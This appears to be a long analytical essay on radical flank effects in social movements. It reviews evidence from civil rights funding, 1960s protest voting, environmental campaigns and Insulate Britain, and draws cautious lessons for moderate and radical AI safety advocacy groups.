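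The study explains the reversal by who gets the blame. Regulators with discretion have to answer for unpopular decisions themselves, so protests threaten their reputation, and they can ease that threat by giving moderates some of what they want. Regulators without discretion can blame the legislators who wrote the law. Legislators have less to fear from protests because activists are usually a small part of the electorate, and legislators can also dismiss the moderates as extremists.

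The researchers measured discretion by counting and weighting state laws that protect private property from regulation, and states with many such laws differ in other ways. But they found the same pattern using the number of agencies involved instead. The opponents also had limited success, since 88% of the applicants eventually got their licences. If the explanation is right, protests should help AI safety groups more when those groups deal with an agency filling in the details of a vague law than when they lobby Congress. The part about Congress is less certain, because the researchers measured regulators' decisions and only inferred how legislators would react.

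### Are weak flanks better than strong ones?

*Strength in Weakness* argues that moderates should prefer a weak radical flank, even though a stronger one might win bigger concessions by posing a bigger threat. A weak flank makes the centre of the movement look moderate and lets it play good cop to the flank's bad cop. A strong flank muddles the movement's message, damages its credibility and provokes a backlash, and the centre can no longer plausibly deny responsibility.

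The evidence comes from Israeli settlers in the West Bank. According to the study, their radical flanks were weak from 1967 to 1983 and from 1997 onward, and helped to extend Israeli control in both periods. Between 1990 and 1996 the flank was strong, and the settlers' reputation, election prospects and geographical spread all suffered. The evidence covers only one movement in three periods, so other events could explain the difference. In 1992, for instance, the Israeli government promised not to build new settlements, which might have held the settlers back whatever their flank did.

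*How Human Boundaries Become State Borders*, by Krause and Eiran, describes in more detail how weak flanks operated in the same conflict. Small groups have little office, wealth or status to lose, so they take risks that the centre avoids, and the government can disown them if things go wrong. They can also act first, so that the government has to remove them if it wants to stop them. In 1968 a group of settlers asked to hold a Passover meal in a Hebron hotel for one night, then announced that they were staying. The government had been unwilling to let them settle there, but it was also unwilling to remove them, and it later authorised a settlement next to the town. Krause and Eiran count 123 settlements that began without authorisation and 106 that the state planned. These figures compare the flank with the state, so they don't show whether weak flanks do better than strong ones.

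Only some of this applies to AI. Protesters have little to lose, and moderates can disown them, as PauseAI disowned Sam Kirchner. But protesters can't create a situation that a government finds awkward to reverse. AI companies can do that more easily, by releasing models that people come to rely on. The settlers also had a government that shared some of their aims, whereas Stop AI wants something that no major government has agreed to.

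The argument for weak flanks is compatible with Baron's models if "weak" means too small to speak for the whole movement. A small group can still worry a company if many voters agree with what it says. But a small group with radical tactics can also start a conflict that the rest of its side has to deal with. *The price of radical flanks and the conflict in Gaza*, which Krause and Eiran wrote during an earlier war there, attributes the rise in rocket fire before that war to flank groups such as Islamic Jihad rather than to the much larger Hamas.

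### Attracting attention

Outspoken groups can draw attention to an issue even when they don't get what they ask for. The American writer Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org urged universities to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies, hoping to "revoke the social license" of the industry. Five years later, few institutions had sold and share prices had hardly moved. But *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, published in The Conversation, concluded from a text analysis of news articles that the campaign had dramatically altered the American debate on climate change.

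Attention helps moderates only if it is on the right subject. Chenoweth and Schock cite research by the political scientist Omar Wasow on American protests in the 1960s and 1970s. Survey respondents tended to name civil rights as the most important issue when nonviolent protests were more frequent, and law and order when violent protests were more frequent. A blockade of OpenAI could similarly get people talking about trespassing instead of extinction. Attention may also hurt a moderate who is close to agreement on an obscure technical amendment that nobody has opposed yet, because it could attract opponents.

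Even a persuasive message can put people off. In an animal welfare experiment, Espinosa (2020) found that campaigners' messages changed participants' beliefs in a way that should have led them to do more for animals. But the messages also provoked reactance, which is resistance to feeling pushed, and this outweighed the change in beliefs. The radical message, which called for abolition, may have caused a backlash, while the moderate one had no significant effect on what people did.

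### Saying it first

Moderates sometimes can't safely support an idea until someone else has raised it. Collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable in the United States only after radical socialist labour organisations mobilised in the early twentieth century, according to research that Chenoweth and Schock cite. Employers may have negotiated out of fear as much as because they were getting used to the ideas, and we can't separate the two using this kind of history.

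Stephen Morris's model of advice suggests when going first helps. In the earlier example, the legislator thought that 30% of advisers were biased, and a warning raised his suspicion of the adviser who gave it to 68%. Now suppose that protesters had already convinced him that half of the people in the field are biased. His suspicion after a warning would be:

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20) ≈ 83%

The protesters would have made the same warning more damaging to a moderate's reputation. But the first person to speak might instead be someone the legislator has reason to trust, such as a former employee with documents. If she convinces him that only 10% of advisers are biased, he will see just a 36% chance that the next adviser to warn him is biased, and his estimate of the chance of high risk will rise to 71%, compared with 45% in the original example. A moderate who wants to speak more freely therefore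 benefits most from independent actors whom officials already believe, who may not be the boldest ones.

### Provoking opponents

The targets of a campaign sometimes retaliate against groups that did not provoke them. Chenoweth and Schock write that violent radicals can harm a peaceful movement by prompting authorities to crack down on everyone in it, leading ordinary people to stop taking part, and keeping away outsiders who might have helped. Their data concern armed groups alongside campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, so a sit-in at an AI company should provoke a much milder response.

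Moderates can be easier to punish than radicals. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'* summarises research on SHAC, an animal-rights campaign with an underground radical wing. It reports that authorities often target moderates as a movement's organisers and leaders. SHAC's moderates knew the risk of associating with radicals but stood by them, and their unity kept the campaign intimidating. The radicals also depended on the moderates, and lost public support once they no longer had an open movement beside them.

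Repression can also help a movement if the public is shocked to see police attack plainly peaceful people and support for them grows. Researchers call this backfire. It depends on protesters staying nonviolent, since a government can more easily justify force against a movement with violent members. But moderates can't rely on backfire. *Waves of Contention* found that under significant state repression, a radical flank brought no benefit up to and including the peak of a wave of activism. Radicals who lacked a formal organisation also appeared to attract more repression.

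The AI industry can respond with money. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political network, spends on elections. Stop AI has no candidates to lose, but the spending threatens legislators whom moderates have spent years getting to know, whether the donors were reacting to a blockade or to a modest bill.

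## What happened to moderate civil rights groups when radicals appeared?

Herbert Haines's work on civil rights funding was the first systematic study of a radical flank effect. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (1988), he argued that militants had helped the moderate groups succeed, contrary to a common view that they had turned white Americans against the whole movement.

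Malcolm X hoped for the same thing. Until 1964 he was the best-known spokesman of the Nation of Islam, which wanted black Americans to live apart from whites, and he had called Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders "chumps". But in 1965 he went to Selma, Alabama, where King was campaigning for voting rights, and said he had come to make King's job easier, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. He thought white people might be more willing to listen to King if they realised "what the alternative is". Dobson (2014), in *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement*, considers it almost certain that Malcolm X had this effect, and Haines tried to measure such effects.

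### Following the money

Haines's 1984 article covers 1957 to 1970, and the figures in his book go back to 1952. He measured outside income, meaning money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. He took a rise in moderates' outside income as a positive effect and a fall as a negative one. He compared seven organisations, listed here from most moderate to most radical.

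| Organisation | Main work in the early 1960s |
|---|---|
| National Urban League | Jobs, education and housing |
| National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) | Court cases, local chapters and, from 1963, daily lobbying in Washington |
| NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund | Court cases, including the defence of jailed protesters |
| Southern Regional Council | Documenting the abuses of segregation and training activists |
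| Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) | King's campaigns, organised through black churches |
| Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) | Freedom Rides, in which black and white passengers defied segregation on buses |
| Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) | Sit-ins and voter registration in the South |

The last three were all committed to nonviolence at the time. Being radical meant breaking segregation laws and going to jail, which is closer to Stop AI's blockades than to a riot.

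The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965 the income of CORE and SNCC generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' income. Many white people had once thought the NAACP was radical, but they could now compare it with groups that alarmed them more.

Most of the increase seems to have gone to the Urban League, the most moderate of the seven groups. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides on social movements, charts the groups' funding with and without the Urban League. The scale goes up to $16 million a year on the chart that includes it, but only $3.5 million on the one that leaves it out.

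Mary Nell Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46% of the outside income in these figures is either estimated or missing. This does limited damage to Haines's argument, which depends on the moderates' income, because he had much better figures for them. The SCLC and CORE were the groups that withheld their full accounts, so the gaps matter more for any estimate of what the radicals lost.

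Morgan also objects that Haines did not make clear how he chose the seven groups. Haines argues that the Nation of Islam and the Black Panthers, an armed group founded in 1966, made the moderates more acceptable, but he gives no income figures for either. Those figures would show whether some donors were rewarding militancy too, though they wouldn't alter his figures for the moderates.

### Other reasons for the rise

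Haines had no way to observe the same moderates without radicals, so other causes could explain some of the increase. One reason to suspect this is that moderates' income began to rise in 1957, but Dobson describes the movement as languishing from that year until students began their sit-ins in early 1960. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* cites research by Craig Jenkins and Abigail Halcli, who found that foundations' support for social movements had been growing steadily since the early 1950s. Some of the later growth may have been a continuation of this trend.

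Donors may also have given out of sympathy. In the spring of 1963, television viewers around the world watched police in Birmingham, Alabama, attack marching children with dogs and water cannon. Someone who donated to the NAACP that summer may have been angry with the police rather than afraid of Malcolm X, and we can't separate the two motives using Haines's figures. The protesters would deserve credit either way, since they had provoked the confrontation. But if donors gave out of sympathy, moderates gained because the protesters looked good, whereas the contrast explanation requires radicals to look worse than moderates.

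The best evidence about donors' motives comes from the Ford Foundation, then the largest foundation in the country. Between 1965 and 1970, it raised grants relating to African Americans from 2.5% to 40% of its domestic spending. By 1970 it was giving the Urban League just over $4 million a year, which appears to have been at least a quarter of the League's outside income, judging by the scale of the chart. The Rockefeller Archive Center writes that riots and the rise of Black Power, a movement for black self-determination, made Ford's staff uncomfortable, and that they responded by trying to strengthen the moderates, which is what Haines's theory predicts.

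But Ford had other reasons to spend more. Christopher Edley, its first African American programme officer, argued for civil rights grants in 1965, before Black Power became a national slogan. He wanted Ford to help put the new Civil Rights Act into practice. The following year Ford got a new president, McGeorge Bundy, who called racial equality the country's most urgent domestic concern. Under his predecessor, staff had treated race as a taboo subject.

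Ford also had ordinary reasons to choose the Urban League and the NAACP, which were long established and professionally run. Edley visited the SCLC, CORE and SNCC and concluded that none could provide steady leadership for the movement. Fear of radicals may therefore better explain how Ford divided its money than why it spent so much.

The Vietnam War gave donors another reason to prefer moderates. Hall shows in *The Response of the Moderate Wing of the Civil Rights Movement* that the NAACP and the Urban League at first opposed the movement taking a stand against the war. SNCC came out against it in January 1966, around the time its income started to fall, so some donors may have left because of its views on foreign policy.

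### Did the moderates take the radicals' money?

Some donors probably moved their gifts from SNCC to the Urban League, which would have helped the League without increasing the movement's total funding. But this can't account for most of the League's gain, because SNCC and CORE had too little to lose. A $5,000 grant was an important addition to SNCC's income in 1961, while Ford gave the League $600,000 for a new headquarters in 1966.

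SNCC and CORE may also have lost white donors who felt unwelcome, even if the groups' militancy didn't frighten them. CORE removed the word "multiracial" from its mission, which made white liberals uneasy.

The moderates publicly distanced themselves from Black Power. Roy Wilkins, who led the NAACP, called it "the father of hatred and the mother of violence", and the NAACP pulled out of a 1966 march because of friction with Black Power activists. *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024), a bachelor's thesis comparing the NAACP with the Black Panthers, treats this disavowal as one of the conditions that produced a positive effect. The disavowal may have helped the NAACP keep its donors in the late 1960s, but it can't explain the earlier gains, because the moderates' income had been rising for nine years before the Panthers existed.

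### Was a richer group a more influential one?

Outside income reflects donors' opinion of a group, which officials did not always share. President Lyndon Johnson worked with King and others on a plan to pass the Civil Rights Act, although Haines placed King's SCLC towards the radical end of his list. Much of the money the Urban League received from Ford in 1966 paid for its headquarters, housing projects and a family planning programme, so it does not measure the League's influence over Congress.

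According to Morgan's summary, Haines also argued that Congress passed its most important laws for black Americans, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, during an unprecedented racial crisis. The laws met long-standing demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, so Haines counted them as benefits that radicals had brought to moderates.

The evidence that radicals helped moderate civil rights groups is good if "radicals" means nonviolent lawbreakers. President Kennedy refused to propose a civil rights law until June 1963, when the protests in Birmingham and the violence against the protesters had made his position very uncomfortable. The evidence is much weaker for the Black Panthers, who appeared after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 had passed. Malcolm X was already famous by 1963, so he may have contributed, but his influence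 is hard to separate from that of the marches.

Public spending is another possible measure. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) describes a study by three social scientists, which found that counties where the civil rights movement was active received almost 50% more money from Johnson's anti-poverty programme than counties where it was not. The most active counties received the most. This spending was closer to what many activists wanted than a donation to a national office was. But counties with strong movements may also have had more people who knew how to apply for federal money, and the comparison does not separate radicals from moderates.

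### What protests did to votes

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) links protesters' tactics to the issues that worried Americans and studies how those tactics affected votes. It argues that a minority with little power can use disruption to get its concerns into the news, but that its tactics affect what the coverage is about. Reporters write about rights when police or mobs attack peaceful protesters, and about crime and disorder when protesters start the violence.

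In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, 48% did. The share naming crime and disorder stayed in single digits until the mid-1960s, then peaked at about 41% in August 1967, after a summer of riots.

To estimate how protests affected elections, Wasow compared each county with itself over time, which removes the influence of fixed differences between counties. He found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in counties close to nonviolent protests, according to a summary by PoliSciData.

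Violent protests are harder to study, because riots may break out in places where white voters were already moving towards the Republicans. Wasow dealt with this by using differences in rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed King's assassination. Rain kept people indoors, so some places had less violence for reasons unrelated to politics. He estimated that the violence probably moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in November. Richard Nixon won the national vote by less than one percentage point, so the riots may have decided the election.

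This method works only if April's rain had no other connection with November's votes. That assumption could fail because rain tends to fall on whole regions at once, and regions differ in their politics. To guard against this, Wasow ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. His estimate also has a wide range, and at the lower end the effect is about the same size as the Democrats' gain near nonviolent protests.

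Other riots have had different effects. Wasow cites Ryan Enos and colleagues, who found that violent protest in Los Angeles mobilised some voters and increased support for certain education ballot measures, and Richard Fording, who found that violence by African Americans led to higher welfare spending under some conditions. Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people should be careful about applying Wasow's results today, because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest and happened when racial tension was near its peak.

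The rioters also weren't members of a radical organisation carrying out a plan, and neither SNCC nor the NAACP could have called them off. They count as part of the movement's radical flank only because white voters saw them that way.

### How income can rise while votes fall

Haines and Wasow can both be right, because few voters are donors. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 white voters each give $50 a year to moderate civil rights groups, for a total of $1,000. After a riot, the donors worry about what will happen if the moderates fail, so they double their gifts, but 40 of the other voters switch from the Democrats to the Republicans. The moderates now receive $2,000 a year, but the Democrats, the party that supports civil rights, have lost 80 votes relative to the Republicans, or eight percentage points.

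A foundation is an extreme case, since its trustees can multiply a group's income without persuading anyone else. Its staff also know that the Urban League did not start a riot. Some voters know this too, but those who want more police on the streets may still vote for Nixon.

Until 1965, nonviolent protest helped the movement with donors, voters and Congress at the same time. In the later 1960s, moderate groups continued to attract money, but many white voters turned against the politicians those groups needed.

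### What the money did to the groups that received it

In 1986, the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert examined an influential theory that professional organisations, with paid staff and outside grants, were responsible for much of the activism of the 1960s. They compared newspaper reports of civil rights protests with funding records and found that the protests came before the funding. According to *Organizational Issues*, they also found that most of the money went to moderate groups, especially after the mid-1960s, and that it "channeled" the movement's organisations in a more moderate direction.

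Chenoweth and Schock cite this study alongside Haines's as evidence that radicals helped moderates. But it also suggests that donors influenced what sort of movement survived. Professional organisations are good at surviving hard times, and they tend to prefer conventional tactics. Many of their members only send money and have no say in what the staff do. A movement that began with student sit-ins could therefore end up run by professional organisations, even if nobody paid the students to change their tactics.

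According to Jenkins and Eckert, some foundations knowingly funded militant groups, apparently because they wanted to support them, and funding did not seem to distract the movement from Black Power. Donors seem to have had more effect on which groups grew than on what the radicals believed.

In an earlier case, a donor changed the aims of a moderate group. *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) examines the NAACP's relations with the Garland Fund, its largest funder in the years around 1930. In 1916 the NAACP began a major campaign against lynching. It organised mass demonstrations, lobbied for a federal law and won an important criminal case in the Supreme Court. Its leaders thought black Americans needed to be safe from mobs before they could make much use of other rights.

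By 1925 the NAACP was badly short of money and had no prospect of large donations for this work. The Garland Fund offered it the biggest gift it had ever received, on the condition that it worked on education. After 1930 the NAACP moved towards the campaign against segregated schools for which it is now famous. Francis calls this "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to influence what a civil rights organisation works on. She thinks the danger is greatest when an organisation is young or in financial trouble and has few other funders. Some AI safety groups are in a similar position.

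Francis read the archives of both the NAACP and the fund, because the funder's papers alone might give too favourable a picture. She coded the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940, 11 sets for each year, to see how often the board discussed racial violence, education, labour and voting. The minutes can show that the board's attention changed, and the letters between the two organisations can show that the fund pressed for the change. It is harder to know what the NAACP would have done without the grant. The NAACP continued to lobby for anti-lynching laws in the 1930s, so it had not dropped the issue altogether.

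Many scholars of civil rights law view funders more favorably, because successful litigation is expensive. The education campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against school segregation, so a defender of the Garland Fund could say that it chose well. Francis deliberately does not judge whether the campaign against lynching would have succeeded. She argues that the NAACP's leaders had different priorities and that the fund's money changed those priorities.

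This case shows a problem with Haines's measure, although it involved no radical flank effect. If he had studied the 1920s, he would have counted the Garland grant as a gain for the NAACP, even though it came with a condition that the NAACP's leaders did not want. Ford's grants to the Urban League could have involved a similar exchange, though the Urban League already worked on jobs and housing and so had less to give up than the NAACP, which was trying to stop lynching.

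### Who gained, and for how long?

The moderates' financial gains lasted for some years after the worst of the unrest. Jenkins and Eckert found that funding for civil rights organisations declined after 1973, once disruption had died down. The decline fits Haines's theory, since donors who give because they fear radicals have less reason to give when the radicals have gone. A loss of public interest could also explain it.

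Donors also made enemies by funding the movement. In 1967 Ford gave CORE's Cleveland chapter $475,000, partly for a voter registration drive in black neighbourhoods. The grant made the front page of *The New York Times*, and by 1969 Bundy was having to defend it in Congress. The Tax Reform Act of that year restricted how foundations could pay for voter registration, which affected moderates as well as radicals. But Ford had already received hate mail and boycott threats in 1966, when its grants were much safer, so opponents objected even when the recipients weren't radical.

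| Measure | Who gained | Who lost | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside income | Moderates, above all the Urban League | CORE and SNCC, after 1965 | From 1957 until about 1973 |
| Federal laws | The whole movement, on demands that moderates had made for years | Defenders of segregation | 1964 and 1965, with lasting effects |
| Votes near nonviolent protests | Democrats | Republicans | Presidential elections from 1964 to 1972 |
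| White votes after violent protests | Republicans | Democrats and the civil rights cause | 1968 |

The evidence that radicals caused these changes is stronger for the laws and the votes than for the income. SNCC and CORE did much to bring about the laws of 1964 and 1965, but much of the money that followed went to organisations that had taken fewer risks.

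## Did radical environmentalists help the mainstream groups?

Radical environmentalists have usually gotten people talking about their issues. They have changed laws less often, mostly when someone could use the attention to bring a lawsuit or threaten sales or votes. There is little direct evidence that they made officials more or less willing to meet moderate groups. The table compares four outside campaigns with one insider campaign that had little public pressure behind it.

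| Campaign | Public debate | Moderates' access to officials | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth First!, US, from 1980 | News coverage of logging in wild forests | Already good; no clear change | A court stopped one road; another group's lawsuit led to much larger gains |
| Climate bill, US, 2009–10 (insiders) | Little organised public support | Excellent | The bill died in the Senate |
| Fossil-fuel divestment, US, from 2012 | Carbon taxes and financial risk moved towards the centre of news coverage | Not measured | No federal carbon tax |
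| Insulate Britain, from 2021 | More attention to home insulation | Probably some gain | New insulation funding, which had other causes too |
| Genetically modified crops, Europe, from 1996 | Growing opposition | Allies in several governments | National bans and a halt to new approvals |

### What Russell Train said about David Brower

David Brower ran the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, from 1952 to 1969 and turned it from a hiking club into a national political force. He argued against compromise, and his newspaper advertisements compared damming the Grand Canyon to flooding the Sistine Chapel.

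People who write about radical flanks often quote a remark about David Brower by Russell Train, a senior environmental official under President Nixon. In High Country News (2000), the Sierra Club's conservation director, Bruce Hamilton, wrote that Train had thanked God for Brower because "he makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable". Earth Island Institute's *David Brower* gives the same wording and adds that Brower liked to repeat it. The two accounts differ on which post Train held, and neither dates the remark. The remark is better evidence of how Brower saw his role than of how Train made decisions.

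Brower later played this role deliberately. After the Sierra Club fired him, he founded Friends of the Earth to "make the Sierra Club appear reasonable", according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). In Stall's interview *David Brower* (1995), he said he wished that Earth First!, a more radical group, were unnecessary, but thought it had also allowed other organisations to "sound a little bolder". It is hard for moderates to benefit fully from both effects, because the bolder they sound, the less they contrast with the radicals.

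Brower's boldness also led the Sierra Club to lose the tax status that let donors deduct their contributions. Politicians angry about the Grand Canyon campaign had lobbied the tax authorities. Hamilton called the loss the greatest gift Brower could have given the club. It no longer had to worry about seeming too political, so it built up its lobbying and began to take part in elections.

### Earth First! and the Oregon forests

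Dave Foreman had been the Wilderness Society's chief lobbyist, and he told The Nation in *Environmentalism Turns 16* that he had been tempted by the thought of becoming an assistant secretary of the interior. A US Forest Service review of 62 million acres of roadless land changed his mind. Under President Carter, whom conservationists had considered sympathetic, the agency recommended protecting about 15 million acres as wilderness and opening 36 million to development.

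Foreman and four others founded Earth First! in 1980. In *Earth First 1, no. 1* (1980), they described the group as "pure, hard-line, radical" and proposed supplementing lobbying with demonstrations and confrontations.

The group's early campaign against the Bald Mountain Road, a logging road in Oregon, shows how radicals and moderates could affect each other. Kerr, who took part in the events, recounts them in *Remembering Ecowarrior Dave Foreman, Part 1*. He worked for a small group that later became the Oregon Natural Resources Council, which sued alongside the Sierra Club in 1982 to stop the road. California had already persuaded a federal court that the Forest Service's review was legally inadequate, and Kerr wanted to use that ruling. The Sierra Club, which was paying the lawyer, refused to use it for political reasons, and the two groups lost the case.

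Before coming to Oregon in 1983, Foreman called Kerr and asked, "Do you want me to damn you or praise you?" Local people and Earth First! members then began blocking the road. By July they had blocked it seven times, and police had arrested 47 people. During one blockade, a contractor's truck pushed Foreman 103 yards.

The news coverage prompted people to ring the Oregon council and ask how they could help. Kerr told them to send money for a second lawsuit. They sent enough to cover the council's costs, and a newly qualified lawyer, Neil Kagan, took the case. He used the California ruling and won an order stopping the road. The Oregon federal district court's record of *Earth First v. Block* (1983) lists Earth First! ahead of the Oregon council among the plaintiffs. Kerr says Kagan did this to honour Earth First!'s part in the campaign.

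Kerr admired Foreman, but his account is more convincing than a general claim that radicals helped, because he describes each step from the blockades to the court order. The legal argument was still decisive, and the Sierra Club could have tried it a year earlier without anyone going to jail.

In December 1983 the council used the same argument to challenge plans for 2.24 million acres across Oregon. Oregon Encyclopedia's *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Block* explains that the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had argued against such lawsuits because they feared Congress would retaliate with laws hostile to wilderness.

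Congress instead expanded wilderness protection. The Forest Service froze timber sales on the disputed land, which alarmed Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon and an ally of the timber industry. He had insisted on terms that would permanently release unprotected land for development, but now accepted a compromise. Congress passed 18 wilderness acts in 1984 and six more by 1989. These acts protected 9.2 million acres, including almost twice as much national forest as the Forest Service had recommended in those states.

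The council broke no laws and wanted much the same thing as the larger groups. It differed from them mainly in having less to lose in Congress, so its success is better evidence for the value of independent actors than for the value of radical tactics. The council also had a good chance of winning. The head of the Forest Service had admitted that March that the government would probably lose such cases. Another plaintiff might have sued before long if the council had not. The larger groups' fear of retaliation may have been reasonable, even though it turned out to be wrong.

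It is harder to credit Earth First! with other gains by the mainstream groups. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues*, the Sierra Club grew from 165,000 members in 1980 to 650,000 in 1991, and the Wilderness Society from 50,000 to 350,000. Herbert Haines might have read these figures as a positive radical flank effect. But James Watt, President Reagan's first interior secretary, opposed conservation so strongly that he raised some groups' membership by as much as 90%, according to The Nation.

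The Wilderness Society then shrank from 404,000 members in 1990 to 300,000 in 1993. High Country News' *Some groups hot, some not* cites analysts who partly blamed the lack of a clear enemy in the White House. Earth First! was still visible in 1990, when its activists organised Redwood Summer, a series of protests against logging in California. Supporters seem to have responded more to hostile officials than to radical groups.

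Earth First! did not visibly damage the larger groups' access either. In 1986 the Sierra Club, the Wilderness Society and the National Wildlife Federation were all on a list of organisations with the best access to decision-makers in Washington. They had been building that access for years, partly by hiring former officials. Some Republicans were already hostile to them. In 1982, a year before the Bald Mountain blockades, House Republicans called environmentalists "extremists" in a report.

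In 1986, Brock Evans, a lobbyist for the Audubon Society, asked how many acres Earth First! had saved. Foreman asked in reply how many acres the lobbyists had given away. The Oregon blockades helped save the forest around one road, while a lawsuit that prominent lobbyists had opposed saved millions of acres. Sowards similarly credits lawsuits and persistent citizen action with influencing companies and legislatures in *The lessons of Redwood Summer, thirty years later*.

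### A climate bill without a movement behind it

Environmental groups had excellent political access in 2009 but failed to get a climate law passed. They wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to pollute. The Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups had formed a coalition with companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy, called the US Climate Action Partnership, which worked out a plan. In June 2009, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill based partly on this plan. Senate leaders gave up on their version in July 2010 without holding a vote.

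The political scientist Theda Skocpol examined the defeat in her 2013 report *Naming the Problem*. In her view, the coalition expected a deal between environmentalists and companies to win over enough Republicans. But Republican voters and activists were turning against climate policy, so Republican politicians had more to fear from their own side than from General Electric. The coalition had no broad national network of supporters to counter that pressure.

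Skocpol compared this with the campaign for health reform. Health Care for America Now, a coalition that included unions and community groups, organised across the country and demanded a public insurance plan. Congress left that plan out but passed the rest of the reform in March 2010. For the next climate bill, Skocpol recommended wider organising and a policy with visible benefits for ordinary people, such as sharing the money from permits among all citizens.

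Joseph Romm, a prominent climate blogger, replied that Skocpol should have put more blame on President Obama, who in Romm's view had not pushed hard enough for the bill. Other explanations are that the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate when unemployment was close to 10%, and that some Democrats represented states that depended on coal. Democrats had also wanted health reform for decades, and Obama put it first. With only one success and one failure to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference came from organising.

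The climate campaign did have a radical flank in Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which opposed the House bill as too weak. But they couldn't threaten many senators' seats, so their opposition did little to make the bill look like a safe compromise. Skocpol's argument is therefore about popular support, which a group can have or lack whether or not it is radical.

The companies' behaviour fits the earlier bargaining example. They had reason to negotiate while a climate law looked likely, since they could influence its terms. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010, after the bill's prospects had worsened.

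### Did the divestment campaign move the debate?

Bill McKibben and 350.org targeted the fossil-fuel industry with their divestment campaign, for which they began mobilising students in 2012. McKibben called the industry "Public Enemy Number One". Earlier climate campaigners had mostly argued for limits on carbon without singling out an industry.

In the text analysis mentioned earlier, Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied about 42,000 articles on climate change that 300 newspapers published from 2011 to 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*. They used software to map the links between people, organisations and issues in the articles, then measured how central each was to the map.

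According to *The McKibben effect* (Roberts 2017), Schifeling and Hoffman first tracked mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment. They then looked at whether the idea of divestment spread separately from the people promoting it, and finally at what else changed in the debate.

The method relies on eigenvectors, a mathematical tool that network researchers use to score importance. In the usual version, an issue scores highly if it has links to other issues that also score highly:

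score of an issue = (1/λ) × (sum of the scores of the issues linked to it)

Here λ is a constant that keeps the scores consistent with one another. An issue can therefore become more central without more articles mentioning it, if it starts to appear alongside more prominent subjects.

Before the second half of 2012, liberal and conservative issues were about equally central, and divestment was peripheral. Divestment and the liberal issues then became much more central into 2013. They fell from late 2014 to mid-2015 but stayed above their starting levels. Centrality scores for liberal issues rose 97% on average, and the carbon tax's score rose 134%.

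The campaign's ideas also reached business readers in a milder form. The Economist, Fortune and Bloomberg discussed "stranded assets", meaning investments such as oil reserves that could lose their value if governments limit emissions. An investor could take this idea seriously without agreeing that oil companies were public enemies. According to The Conversation, investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England took over from grassroots activists in spreading the message.

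McKibben took his figures from a 2011 report on "unburnable carbon" by Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank. Campaigners made the analysts' argument famous, and the financial press then took more interest in it. Policy organisations may benefit most from outspoken allies when they already have a proposal ready for a wider audience.

Other events could explain some of the change. Severe weather and carbon pollution were among the liberal issues that became more central. Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, and in June 2013 Obama announced a plan to cut carbon pollution from power stations. The link between the campaign and stranded assets is more convincing, because both concern the risks of owning fossil-fuel companies.

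An issue can also become central because people attack it. An article warning that a carbon tax would ruin the economy still links the tax to a prominent subject. The results therefore show which ideas journalists were discussing, but not that readers or legislators agreed with them.

Schifeling and Hoffman found that Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism for climate change, had much less effect on the debate than the campus divestment campaign. They suggested that a radical demand must be close enough to mainstream views for others to restate it in mainstream terms. This is plausible, but a single book may have less effect than a campaign on many campuses, whatever the book argues.

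Roberts wrote that 749 institutions with about $5.53 trillion in investments had joined the divestment campaign by September 2017. The dollar figure is the total size of their funds, so it is a poor measure of how many fossil-fuel shares they sold. Congress did not pass a carbon tax. The study also ended before the 2016 presidential election, which an opponent of climate policy won.

### Insulate Britain

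In September 2021, members of Insulate Britain began blocking major roads, including the motorway around London, to press the government to pay for insulating Britain's homes. The public disliked the blockades, and the group later said its direct action had not achieved its goals.

Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, was more positive. Its researcher Cathy Rogers cites the group as an example of radicals helping moderates. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab credits the protests with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, after which more moderate groups made progress and the government changed its policies.

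The timing makes this hard to prove. In the month the blockades began, soaring gas prices put several British energy suppliers out of business. Prices rose again after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. When the government announced a £1 billion insulation scheme that November, it presented the scheme as a way to cut energy bills, and it would have had good reason to cut them even without the blockades.

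The protests could still have influenced which solution people thought of. A government facing high energy bills can insulate homes, but it can also subsidise gas or drill for more of it. Insulate Britain's demand was in its name, so even hostile reports about traffic jams mentioned insulation.

The protests may also have made it riskier for others to demonstrate. After further disruption by Insulate Britain and groups such as Just Stop Oil, Parliament passed the Public Order Act 2023, which made it a crime for protesters, whatever their cause, to lock themselves to objects or each other in ways that could cause serious disruption.

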